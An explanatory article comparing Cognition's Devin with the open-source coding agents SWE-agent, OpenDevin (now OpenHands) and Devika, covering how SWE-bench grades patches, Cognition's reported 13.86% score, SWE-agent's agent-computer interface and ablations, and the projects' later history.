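# OpenDevin, SWE-agent and Devika: open responses to Cognition's Devin

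## Devin's launch and the benchmark score it reported

Devin is an AI system for software engineering that the American start-up Cognition announced on 12 March 2024. Three open-source systems for the same work appeared within three weeks: OpenDevin (now OpenHands), SWE-agent and Devika. Anyone may read, run and change their code, which nobody outside Cognition could do with Devin's. OpenDevin began as a volunteer project and later became a company, SWE-agent came from researchers at Princeton University, and a single developer in India started Devika. Observers compared these systems mainly by their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests. Cognition had reported a record score of 13.86% for Devin on this benchmark. Whether the open systems caught up with Devin depends largely on what that figure measured.

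In the announcement, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu (2024), described a system that could plan and carry out engineering jobs requiring thousands of decisions, reporting its progress and taking corrections from the user along the way. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox (an isolated environment where its commands run without touching the user's machine). In the demonstrations, it built a website that simulates the Game of Life and put it online, set up the fine-tuning of a language model from a link to a research repository, fixed a logarithm bug in the algebra library sympy, and did a computer-vision job from the freelance site Upwork. Cognition was then a small company that had recently raised $21 million. By May 2026, investors valued it at $26 billion, according to Turing Post.

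SiliconANGLE's *Cognition launches Devin, a generative AI-powered coding engineer* (2024) reported that Devin was in private preview and that only a few journalists had used it. Everyone else could join a waitlist, and Cognition did not make Devin generally available until 10 December 2024. According to The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming*, the company had disclosed neither Devin's architecture nor the AI models it used. Cognition later published *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents*, which compares Devin running on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, so by then at least part of the product relied on another company's models.

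On 15 March, Cognition published its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), along with the code changes that Devin had produced on the benchmark and the program that graded them. Outsiders could therefore check the score without access to Devin, and contributors to OpenDevin later re-graded the changes.

### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent when it repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback on them. On a programming task, the model might request a search of the code for a function name. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which then requests further actions in turn, such as opening a file, editing it and running a test. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit on time or cost.

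The software around the model, called its scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, prompts and memory. In an interview that Anthropic published, Wu said Cognition's harness consists of prompts, tool definitions, context management, run monitoring and guardrails, all tuned to the specific model.

A scaffold can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's scores on one version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold, which retrieved some files and let the model answer, to 28.3% with CodeR, a later system. A SWE-bench score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, as the evaluation company Vals AI also points out. Because Cognition did not name Devin's model, readers in March 2024 could not tell how much of the 13.86% came from the model and how much from Cognition's engineering.

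### How SWE-bench works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue. A developer may respond with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the developers' fix, and kept only the candidates in which the fix made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks, including 850 from the web framework Django.

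For each task, the system receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the developers' fix. It must resolve the issue by producing a patch, a file listing the lines to be changed. It does not see the tests used for grading. The grading program then takes a clean copy of the same version of the repository, adds the developers' tests, applies the patch and runs the tests.

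A task counts as resolved only if the patch passes every test in two groups. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch fixes the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch has broken something else. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that cannot be applied scores zero. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that a system resolves.

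Much of the difficulty is in finding the code to change. The average issue is 195 words long. The average repository has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, but the developers' fix, known as the reference patch, changes an average of 33 lines.

Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so SWE-bench also has an easier subset of 300, called SWE-bench Lite. According to SWE-bench, Lite is a sample of the tasks left after removing those whose issue has fewer than 40 words or contains images or outside links, those whose reference patch touches more than one file, and those whose tests check the wording of error messages.

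OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, five months after Devin's launch, because it had found that some of the original tasks were close to impossible. In one, the issue is only a question about why the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a certain setting, but the solution must produce a deprecation warning to pass the hidden test. The warning's exact wording was chosen later by scikit-learn's developers, in a discussion the agent cannot see. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI acknowledges that this strict filter probably removed some good tasks too. Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best resolve rate on them was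 33.2%, against 16% on the full benchmark.

Scores on the three sets are therefore not interchangeable, and Devin's comes from the full set, which includes the faulty tasks. Its score also reflects the state of AI coding at the time. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies at around 80% in 2026, and Vals AI has archived the benchmark.

### Cognition's test

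Cognition drew 570 of the 2,294 tasks at random, about a quarter, to save time. For each task, Devin received a standard prompt with the issue text and a copy of the repository with a working Python environment, but no other user input. Cognition had deleted all later commits (saved changes) from the repository's history and removed its link to GitHub, because Devin could otherwise have downloaded the real fix with a single command. Devin had up to 45 minutes per task. The grading program then restored the original test files, in case Devin had altered them, and collected Devin's other changes as a patch. Finally, it added the developers' tests and ran them.

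Devin resolved 79 of the 570 tasks, or 13.86%. The standard formula gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a run on all 2,294 tasks could plausibly have scored between 11% and 16%. Cognition did not report a margin of error.

Devin had a web browser and the fixes are public, so it might have copied answers. Cognition's staff checked the successful runs by hand and reported that Devin had not looked up any of the fixes. The underlying models had presumably seen code from these popular repositories in training, but so had the models that Cognition compared Devin with.

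One of the successes, a scikit-learn task numbered 10870, shows how Devin benefits from testing and revising its work. The issue suggested a fix that was slightly wrong. Devin followed it literally and inserted the line `self.lower_bound_ = max_lower_bound` just before the function's `return self`, where `max_lower_bound` did not yet exist. It then copied the test code from the issue into the project's test file and ran it. The run produced errors, Devin corrected its edit, and the second run passed. A model that writes its patch in a single attempt would have submitted the first version. Cognition also reported that 72% of the passing runs took more than ten minutes, and took this as a sign that iterating helps, although running time alone is weak evidence of how Devin used the time.

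The grading is strict. In scikit-learn task 10774, Devin had to add an option to all of the library's dataset loaders. It changed several files correctly but missed two, so it received no credit. It also failed a sympy task about comparing rounded numbers because it edited the wrong class.

### The baselines

Wu's announcement compared Devin's 13.86% with two earlier results, 1.96% and 4.80%. Both came from experiments by Jimenez and colleagues in which Claude 2, an Anthropic model, wrote a patch from a single prompt without running any code.

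For the 1.96% score, a retrieval system chose the files that the model would see. It used BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with the issue as the query. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens (fragments of words) of code, BM25 found none of the files in the reference patch on almost half of the tasks. For the 4.80% score, the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the developers had edited. Cognition calls the first setting "unassisted" and the second "assisted".

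Cognition wrote that neither setting is strictly comparable with an agent's. Devin received no list of files, which put it at a disadvantage against the assisted model, but unlike either baseline it could move freely through the whole repository. Cognition's chart used the higher baseline, which was less flattering to Devin. Cognition had weaker precedent for using a 25% sample. It called this the original paper's strategy, but Jimenez and colleagues used a quarter of the tasks only for GPT-4, for budget reasons.

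The comparison also left out newer models, including Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, which The Decoder remarked were already available. When the SWE-bench team tested Claude 3 Opus with the same BM25 retrieval, it resolved 3.79% of the full benchmark, nearly double Claude 2's rate. It reached 9.39% when given only the passages that the developers had edited, with 15 lines of surrounding code on each side. That setup helps the model a lot by showing it where the bug is, but the result suggests that a newer model could account for part of Devin's lead.

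Cognition did not report how a plain agent, with a known model and only a command line, performed on the same 570 tasks, which would have been a more telling comparison. The increase from 4.80% to 13.86% therefore combines the effects of whatever model Devin used, the scaffold Cognition built, and Devin's ability to run code and try again. The result is good evidence that agents did much better on SWE-bench than models answering once, but much weaker evidence that Devin was better than other agents, because the comparison included no other agents.

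Cognition also tested Devin on 100 tasks in which it saw the final tests along with the issue. The resolve rate rose to 23%, though with 100 tasks the margin of error is about eight points either way. Devin could not cheat by editing the tests, because the grading program erased any such edits, but Cognition still said the result was not comparable with other SWE-bench scores. In one Django task that Devin solved only in this setting, it added a print statement, ran the test, and used the output to work out the edit. Another Django task requires an error message with exact wording that no system could guess from the issue. Cognition concluded that a perfect score is impossible without seeing the tests. Months later, OpenAI's screening showed how common such hidden requirements were.

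The first open project, OpenDevin, started on the day of the announcement. *One Year of OpenHands* (Neubig, 2025) dates its beginning to 12 March 2024. The GitHub record in Ecosyste.ms' *OpenDevin* shows that the repository was created at 03:33 UTC on 13 March, still the evening of the 12th in the United States. Devika's repository followed on 21 March, according to Ecosyste.ms, and the Princeton group released SWE-agent on 2 April, according to noze's *SWE-agent*.

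## SWE-agent and the agent-computer interface

The Princeton University researchers who had built SWE-bench the year before released SWE-agent in April 2024. Their project page gave its score as 12.29% on the full benchmark, not far below the 13.86% that Cognition had reported for Devin on a sample. The team said the agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 and published the code under the permissive MIT licence. A paper followed in May and appeared at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It gives a slightly higher score, 12.47%, and measures how much the software around the model contributes when the model stays the same, a question Cognition's report had left open.

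### A new kind of computer user

Programmers can do nearly everything in a shell, a program such as bash that takes typed commands and prints their output. Most still work in an editor such as VSCode, which marks errors, jumps between files and displays each change. Yang and colleagues argue that language models are another kind of computer user, with their own strengths and weaknesses, and also need software built for them. A model has to process every word it receives, including irrelevant lines that a person would skim past. This costs money and uses memory, and distracting text can make the model's work worse. The models of early 2024 also could not operate graphical programs directly.

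The researchers call the layer between the model and the computer the agent-computer interface, or ACI. It consists of the commands the agent can use and the form in which it receives the results. A plain shell is also an ACI, but the researchers claim that the same model will solve more tasks with an interface designed for it. They designed theirs by reading runs on a few development tasks, separate from the test set, and changing the interface wherever the agent got stuck. They then used 37 development tasks to choose settings such as the number of lines to display.

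This work produced four design principles. Commands should be simple, because many shell commands have dozens of options and a model does better with a few options and short documentation. Commands should also be compact, so that one action completes a step such as changing several lines of a file. Feedback should show the model only what its action changed. The interface also needs guardrails that catch common mistakes immediately, because the models often failed to recover from their own errors.

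### The commands

At each turn, the model writes a short thought and one command, and SWE-agent runs the command in a Docker container. The model can use ordinary shell commands, for example to run Python or the project's tests, as well as SWE-agent's own commands for searching, reading and editing files.

`find_file` searches for a file by name, `search_dir` searches for text throughout a folder, and `search_file` searches for text in one file. If a search has more than 50 matches, SWE-agent shows none of them and suggests a more specific query. `search_dir` lists only the files that contain a match, with the number of matches in each. According to the launch notes by Yang and colleagues, showing more of the text around each match confused the model.

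The `open` command displays up to 100 numbered lines of a file and notes how many lines are above and below. The agent can scroll or jump to a given line. In a plain shell, the usual command for reading a file prints all of it, which can flood the model's context (the limited amount of text it can process at once). Other shell commands print a chosen range, but the model then has to calculate the next range each time it reads on, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

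To change the open file, the agent gives `edit` a first line, a last line and the replacement text. SWE-agent makes the change and runs flake8, a Python code checker, looking only for serious faults such as broken indentation or undefined names. If there are none, it displays the new version. Otherwise it undoes the edit and returns the error, the code as the edit would have left it, and the original code. When the researchers left out the error, the agent could misdiagnose its mistake, and when they left out the rejected version, it more often repeated the same command.

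SWE-agent also shortens the history it sends to the model. It keeps the five most recent results in full and cuts each older one to a single line, but it keeps all of the model's own thoughts and commands. If a command prints nothing, SWE-agent returns a sentence confirming that it ran, so that the model does not treat the empty output as a failure. Each run starts with a demonstration, which is the full record of a successful run on another task. The run ends when the agent enters `submit`, which turns its edits into a patch.

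### One edit, two ways

In Yang and colleagues' example, sympy task 24102, an agent with `edit` needs one action to modify the file instead of the several needed with shell commands.

The shell offers two main ways to edit a file, both awkward for a model. The agent can overwrite the file, but then it has to write out every unchanged line again and risks a new mistake in any of them. Or it can use `sed`, a utility that finds and replaces text, which works for a single line. A change across several lines tends to take several `sed` commands, each with the right indentation and punctuation. Neither method prints anything, so the agent must use another action to check the result.

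With `edit`, the agent can refer directly to the numbered lines it is shown. In another run, it added a condition to `diophantine.py`, a 3,093-line file, requiring all the powers in an equation to be the same. It entered `edit 404:407`, the new text for those four lines and an end marker, and SWE-agent displayed the updated code. Overwriting the file from the shell would have meant reproducing more than 3,000 lines.

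However, the syntax check can also hinder the agent. In a task from the solar-energy library pvlib, the agent deleted the argument `orientation_strategy` from the first lines of a function while code further down still used it. SWE-agent rejected the edit because it left the name undefined. If the agent meant to remove the argument, it had to remove the later uses first, because the function was too long to fit in the window. Yang and colleagues accept this as a drawback of the guardrail, which is worthwhile only if it prevents enough errors to make up for the edits it obstructs.

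### Scores and ablations

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks (12.47%) and 54 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite (18.0%). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 10.46% and 13.0% with the same interface, although the team had developed it for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also tried open models, including Llama 3, but they performed poorly. Llama 3 could take in only about 8,000 tokens, too few for a long run.

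To test their thesis, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a plain shell with no special commands. This agent resolved 11.0% of Lite, or 7.3% without a demonstration. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.7% when it had one attempt to write a patch from files a search system had picked. Running commands and trying again therefore added about eight points, and SWE-agent's interface added seven more.

The paper's introduction gives the interface's advantage as 10.7 points, which is too high. That figure matches a comparison between SWE-agent with a demonstration and the shell-only agent without one. The advantage is 7.0 points when both agents have a demonstration and 9.0 points when neither does.

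The team also ran ablations, changing one part of SWE-agent at a time and rerunning it on Lite. The table uses the figures from the conference paper by Yang and colleagues.

| Change to SWE-agent | Resolve rate on Lite | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | – |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| `edit` without the syntax check | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Search results one by one | 12.0% | −6.0 |
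| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Viewer displays 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Viewer displays the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |

With 300 tasks, a single score has a sampling error of about four points either way. All the variants ran on the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable, but chance also affects each run. When the team ran SWE-agent six times on Lite, the overall score was fairly steady, but the outcomes on individual tasks changed considerably. SWE-agent solved 23 fewer tasks without `edit`, and that effect is almost certainly real. It solved 18 fewer with one-by-one search and 16 fewer with the whole-file view, which is fairly good evidence that both hurt performance. The syntax check, the search commands, the shortened history and the demonstration each account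 for nine tasks or fewer, so the ablations are weak evidence that any one of them helps.

The researchers modelled one-by-one search on the search function in text editors made for people. The agent saw one match at a time and entered `next` to move on. A person would stop after a few matches or rephrase the search, but the agent tended to go through every match, and could use up its budget or its context. It scored 3.7 points lower than an agent with no search commands. That gap is within the range of chance, so the agent's recorded behaviour is stronger evidence than its score that a tool suited to people can hinder a model.

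### How the runs went

Most successful runs began with an attempt to reproduce the bug. In 156 of the 286, the agent's first three actions were to create a file, write a short script in it and run the script. It then searched for the faulty code. From about the fifth turn, it mostly alternated between editing and running code.

Editing remained difficult even with the special command. In 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark, SWE-agent rejected at least one edit. An agent starting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting it right, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failed attempt.

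Yang and colleagues also found that successful runs tended to be shorter and cheaper than unsuccessful ones. The median successful run took 12 steps and cost $1.21, while unsuccessful runs averaged 21 steps and $2.52. The agent submitted 93% of its successful patches before reaching the team's limit of $4 per task, so the researchers doubted that a bigger budget would raise the score much.

The team had GPT-4o sort 248 unsuccessful runs on Lite by cause of failure. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 87% of a hand-labelled sample. In 52% of the failures, the patch was wrong or too narrow to fix the general problem. Another 23.4% came from a series of failed edits. A better editor might have prevented some of these, but an interface can help much less when the model has misunderstood the bug.

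On Lite, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 26% of the Django tasks but only 10% of those from sympy. In *SWE-agent paper uses SymPy*, Aaron Meurer (2024) told sympy's mailing list that a system with this success rate would not replace human developers any time soon. He also thought the benchmark favoured more straightforward issues.

### mini-SWE-agent

The team released SWE-agent 1.0 in 2025. By April 2025, Yang and colleagues were also offering SWE-agent for offensive cybersecurity and competitive programming, with interfaces that users could configure. Later that year, the team released mini-SWE-agent, which has almost none of the interface that the 2024 paper recommended.

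The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is bash. It has no file viewer, search commands or `edit`, and it does not shorten old results. It appends each command and its output to the conversation that the model receives at the next step.

mini-SWE-agent also runs every command as a separate process, whereas SWE-agent kept one shell session open. The mini-SWE-agent *FAQ* explains that in an open session, the scaffold cannot easily tell when a command has finished, and a bad command can kill the session. With separate processes, a change of folder does not carry over to the next command, so the model has to state the folder each time. Some models do this without being told to.

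With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model with its own unpublished scaffold. The SWE-agent team, which had spent more than a year working on the larger system, wrote in its launch post that it was "pretty stunned". With the same small scaffold, newer models scored higher. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 74%, according to the SWE-agent team, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 76.8%, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems. These scores can't be compared with the 12.47% from 2024, which comes from the full benchmark.

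### Whether custom interfaces still matter

These scores do not contradict the 2024 experiments, in which GPT-4 Turbo resolved fewer tasks with a bare shell, because the models have changed since. According to the team, developers in 2024 had optimised their models for chat, but by 2025 they were training them to work as coding agents. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) describes bash as a native language for the leading models. If so, training has taught the models to cope with the shell that SWE-agent was designed to improve on.

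To compare the two interfaces fairly, the team tested the same recent models with both in *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models write programs that compete in game-like arenas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each climbed two ranked ladders, once with mini-SWE-agent and once with SWE-agent. The models reached the same rank with both in four of the six comparisons, and ranked one or two places higher with SWE-agent in the other two. They rarely used SWE-agent's extra navigation tools, and its editor sometimes conflicted with how they tended to work. The codebases were small, so the tools might help more in a large project.

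Comparisons on SWE-bench Verified support the same conclusion. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6% for SWE-agent to 53.6% for PatchPilot, although some of this spread may come from differences between the two versions of the model that Anthropic released in 2024. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent is only 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500, behind OpenHands, a far larger system. The survey also finds that AI companies' own scores are 2 to 4 points above the best open ones. It attributes this to better prompts, choosing among several candidate solutions and more computing power, none of which depends on special commands.

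*Is Bash All You Need?* tested five interfaces on simulated office work in software companies, banking, consulting and law. Bash alone scored higher than the two interfaces without a shell, and adding specialised tools to bash brought no detectable gain. The second comparison is the relevant one for SWE-agent, which also added its commands to a shell. However, the study could have missed a small benefit, and office work differs from repairing a large codebase.

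The choice of scaffold can still affect the results. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the systems that run AI models, compared mini-SWE-agent with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each running its own company's model. Performance and resource use differed between scaffolds. But the commercial products also had different instructions and workflows, and only mini-SWE-agent had a limit of 350 steps, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the tools.

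The evidence supports the 2024 thesis for the models of 2024 but gives little reason to build special search and editing commands for today's leading models. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also treats ACIs as transitional, but because it predicts that developers will redesign software so that machines can call it directly. With mini-SWE-agent, models instead got better at using existing software.

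In a notice still on SWE-agent's page in June 2026, Yang and colleagues wrote that mini-SWE-agent had superseded it and that most of their development effort now went into the smaller system. They had released version 2.3.0 of mini-SWE-agent that May. SWE-bench's maintainers use it to compare language models on equal terms, giving each model only a shell, and *SWE-Serve* adopted it for its main leaderboard in September. The SWE-agent team still recommends the original system to people who want to experiment with different tools or ways of handling an agent's history.

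## OpenDevin, now OpenHands, and Devika

OpenDevin and Devika were volunteer attempts to copy Devin, and both drew a large following on GitHub in the spring of 2024. OpenDevin is now OpenHands, which has a company behind it and about 500 contributors. Work on Devika appears to have ended by the autumn of 2025.

### How OpenDevin began

Binyuan Hui and Junyang Lin, who created OpenDevin, worked on Alibaba's Qwen language models, according to Neubig. At first their repository contained only a README, a text file introducing the project. In *From README to open source movement*, Hevesi (2024) collected the memories of three people who joined early. One of them, software engineer Robert Brennan, had searched the web for "is Devin open source?" and found a single paragraph announcing a plan to build an open version.

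Graham Neubig, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studied AI agents, noticed that the project had a great many stars (GitHub users' way of bookmarking projects they like) but no code. Lin and Hui wanted to start with an architecture diagram and a plan. Neubig offered to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that same night to make an interface that looked like Devin's, so others could start building on it. Brennan thinks this helped, because contributors could see where the project was heading even though the interface did nothing yet. Cognition's demonstration video had also shown them which features to aim for.

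Xingyao Wang, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, was already researching agents that act by writing code. He had not expected to reach anything like Devin until the fifth year of his PhD. He joined OpenDevin partly to keep his work in use. In his experience, research code that nobody else uses is out of date within six months, whereas contributors to a popular project would help maintain it.

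In an early README, which survives in a copy of the repository on GitHub, the volunteers said their mission was to "replicate, enhance, and innovate upon Devin". They soon widened it to building agents that can do many kinds of work on a computer. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting platform and reports more than 2,100 contributions from over 188 people. The team awarded authorship of the paper using a points system based on pull requests. Wang led the project, Brennan began designing the architecture, and Frank Xu of Carnegie Mellon developed the web-browsing tools.

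### CodeAct and the event stream

OpenHands' default agent uses CodeAct, a design that Wang and other researchers had proposed in an earlier paper, in which the agent acts by writing and running code. At each step it can send the user a message or run a shell command, Python code or a browser instruction. Many other agents of the time chose from a fixed list of tools and filled in the details of each call in a structured format.

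A CodeAct agent can combine many operations in one action by writing code. To rename a setting in 40 files, for example, it can write a short loop, while an agent whose only editing tool changes one file at a time needs 40 calls. A CodeAct agent can also write a function for a job that no existing tool covers. Wang and colleagues add that a few general actions are easier to maintain than a long list of specialized ones. They cite the earlier CodeAct paper as evidence that the design is reliable.

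In OpenHands, the agent chooses each action, and a separate component called the runtime executes it and returns an observation, such as the output of a command. The event stream records these actions and observations in order, along with the user's instructions and feedback. A user can therefore correct the agent in the middle of a task, and the correction becomes part of the model's input at the next step.

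### One action through the loop

Wang and colleagues illustrate the design with a minimal agent of about 30 lines. Its main function, `step`, takes the current state of the task and returns one action. The state contains the event stream and some bookkeeping, including the cost of model calls so far.

Suppose a user has asked this agent to repair a failing test. `step` first builds a prompt from a fixed system message, followed by every earlier action and its observation. It sends the prompt to the language model, which might return the command `pytest tests/test_dates.py` with a note that this will show the error. `step` detects the shell command and returns a `CmdRunAction` containing it. If the model had written Python, `step` would have returned an `IPythonRunCellAction`, and it would have turned ordinary text into a message to the user.

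The runtime sends the command to a small server inside the sandbox. The server runs it in a bash shell and returns the output, including the error from the failed test. OpenHands adds the command and its output to the event stream and calls `step` again. The prompt now contains the error, so the model can look for the faulty code. The loop continues until the model gives a finish command and `step` returns an `AgentFinishAction`.

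A developer can therefore build a new agent by writing a new `step` function and leaving the execution to OpenHands. The platform had more than ten agents when the paper came out. Some, called micro agents, reuse most of an existing agent and add a prompt for one kind of task, so a contributor can make one with little programming. The minimal agent's weakness is that its prompt grows with every step, because it sends the whole history to the model each time.

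### The sandbox, the skills library and delegation

For each session, OpenHands starts a Docker container with a bash shell, a Python session and a Chromium browser. The browser accepts actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling, and returns information such as the page's underlying code, a screenshot and a list of open tabs. Users can supply their own container image with the operating system and software their project needs, and OpenHands installs its server in that image.

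OpenHands connects the container to a folder with the files the user wants the agent to work on. The agent must be able to change these files, so the sandbox cannot protect them from a bad edit.

Wang and colleagues agreed with the SWE-agent team that a well-designed agent-computer interface matters, but they worried about the work of maintaining many special tools. They put their tools in AgentSkills, a Python package that OpenHands loads automatically into the agent's Python session. Contributors can add a tool by writing an ordinary function. The team accepts a tool only if a model could not easily write the code itself, or if the tool calls another AI model. The library has no function for reading CSV tables, for example, because language models can already do that with pandas, a common Python library. It includes `edit_file` and scrolling commands, which the team adapted from SWE-agent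 and another open agent, Aider, as well as functions that read PDFs and describe images.

This rule makes the library depend on what models cannot yet do, so a better model may make a skill unnecessary. Editing was still difficult for models in 2024. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent struggled with long files even with the special commands.

An agent can also hand part of a task to another agent, using an `AgentDelegateAction`. The default agent, CodeActAgent, had limited browsing abilities and could pass web tasks to a specialised BrowsingAgent. With GPT-4o, CodeActAgent completed 14.5% of the tasks in the web benchmark WebArena by delegating them, compared with 14.8% when BrowsingAgent received them directly. The comparison does not show whether two agents work better than a single agent with good browsing tools.

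### From volunteer project to company

Brennan told Hevesi that investors began contacting the volunteers within a week or two of the project taking off. He asked the other leading contributors whether they wanted to start a company. Neubig agreed at once, and Wang needed some persuading because he was in the middle of his PhD. Lin, Hui and another early contributor, Bowen Li, preferred to stay in their jobs at Alibaba and a Chinese research laboratory. Brennan, Wang and Neubig therefore founded the company without either of the people who created OpenDevin.

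Neubig (2024) announced the company All Hands AI on 15 July 2024 in *Introducing All Hands AI*. He argued that volunteers alone could not run extensive experiments or finish a polished product, because both take full-time staff and computing power. The project was still called OpenDevin, a name Neubig later described as a homage to Devin. It had become OpenHands by 5 September, when Brennan (2024) reported a seed round led by the venture firm Menlo in *All Hands Announces $5M to Scale AI Agent for Software Development*. The company later took the same name.

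On 18 November 2025 the company announced that it had raised another $18.8 million in a round led by Madrona (Brennan, 2025, *We’ve Just Raised $18.8M to Build the Open Standard*). The two rounds total $23.8 million, only a little more than the $21 million Cognition had raised before it launched Devin.

The founders gave Hevesi several reasons for keeping agents open. Brennan wants to control the tools he builds into his work, and considers the technology too powerful for any single company to hold. Wang emphasises reproducibility, since outsiders who can run the code can find its mistakes. Devin's launch supports his point, because outsiders could re-grade Cognition's published patches but could not run Devin. Neubig argues that without a shared project, 50 companies would each build much the same agent. This argument is weaker for simple agents now that the core of mini-SWE-agent takes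 about 100 lines of code, but it may still hold for the larger systems that companies need around an agent.

The company earns its money from those larger systems. Brennan promises that the open-source project will always be as powerful as possible for individual developers, and that all the company's research on code generation will go into it. About a third of the engineers do this research. The paid features are for teams, and include user management, cloud hosting and tools for coordinating work. Brennan does not say how these features are licensed, so it is unclear how much of their code is closed. VibeTested's *Best open-source coding agent* (2026) lists a free self-hosted version, a team version at $500 a month for up to ten people, and an enterprise version with negotiated prices.

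### OpenHands in 2026

Developers can now build agents with the Software Agent SDK, a Python library from OpenHands. Its repository also contains Agent Server, the backend that runs the agents. A profile published with Brennan's talk *Sandboxes Aren't Optional* lists the company's own figures for August 2026: 85,000 GitHub stars, 500 contributors and more than 9 million downloads.

The main commercial product is OpenHands Enterprise, built around the Agent Control Plane. OpenHands' *From Agents to Systems* (6 May 2026) describes it as a layer for managing hundreds of agents across an organisation. Administrators can decide what each agent may access, set budgets for users, and trace every conversation to the person who started it. They can also define a job once, such as updating a software dependency, and have agents repeat it across many repositories on a schedule or whenever a new version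 comes out.

In June 2026 the company added Agent Canvas, an open-source control centre that runs in a web browser. Besides OpenHands' own agent, it can run Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It communicates with them through the Agent Client Protocol, an open standard. Customers can keep their existing subscriptions, according to OpenHands' *Agent Canvas*. OpenHands' *Introducing Agent Canvas* says users can run the agents on their own machine, in Docker containers or on remote servers.

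Brethof AI's *OpenHands Agent Canvas review* recommended the program with some reservations after a hands-on test. The program is free under the MIT licence and needs no account, but it was still in beta, and by default the agent saved changes to the project's history without asking. The reviewers also found that the program contacted the company's analytics service before they answered the question about sharing data, and again after they declined.

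OpenHands began as an open alternative to Devin, so supporting rival agents is a considerable change. The change fits Brennan's division of the field, in *The Software Agent Control Plane*, into the harness that runs the model in a loop, the environments where agents work, and the control plane that manages many agents. If simple harnesses now perform almost as well as elaborate ones, as the mini-SWE-agent results suggest, a company has more to gain from selling the management tools.

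### Devika

Devika's creator, Mufeed VH, was a 21-year-old from Kerala who ran a security start-up called Stition.AI. He told the Indian technology outlet AIM that the project began as a joke (*Meet the 21-Year-Old Creator of Devika, the Indian Open Source Devin Alternative*). After seeing Devin's demonstration, he posted on X that an Indian version could be called Devika. So many people offered to work on it that he decided to build it, and he had a promising version after about 20 hours of work over three days. The repository topped GitHub's trending list from 24 to 27 March, according to Star History's *stitionai/devika*.

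Devika's documentation describes a chain of "agents", each of which is a separate prompt to a language model. The planner turns the user's request into a list of steps, and the researcher turns that plan into search queries. Devika runs the searches on Bing and downloads the top results, and a formatter extracts the useful text from them. The coder writes the program from the plan and this text, and Devika saves the files. For each prompt, Devika fills in a template, sends it to the model and checks that the reply has the expected structure.

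In this first pass, Devika follows a fixed sequence of steps and does not run the program it wrote. If the user sends another message, the model classifies it as a request to run the code, fix a bug, add a feature or do one of a few other jobs, and Devika calls the matching component. OpenHands' agent can run a test, see an error and change its approach within a single task. Devika's documentation describes a comparable loop only for web browsing, where the model reads a page, chooses an action such as `CLICK 12`, and gets the updated page.

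The fixed chain is better suited to writing small new programs than to repairing large codebases, as SWE-bench requires. Devika has a utility that combines all the code files in a folder into one text, apparently for the model to read. Mufeed recommended Claude 3, which could take in 200,000 tokens, but an average SWE-bench repository is far larger than that.

According to Devika's README on Ecosyste.ms, many features were broken or missing, and matching Devin's SWE-bench score was an "overly ambitious" goal. Mufeed told AIM that Devika was more like an intern than a replacement for an engineer, and that he still wanted it to do things Devin could already do, such as signing up for Reddit and posting there. The README contains no SWE-bench score for Devika, and there is no sign that Mufeed ever published one.

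Devika had 16,348 GitHub stars by 27 April 2024. What's Trending in AI's *devika* (2026) counted 19,508 in June 2026, so Devika gained more than four-fifths of its stars in its first five weeks. SWE-agent had 19,474 in the same count, although it has influenced research much more, which suggests that stars measure attention better than use.

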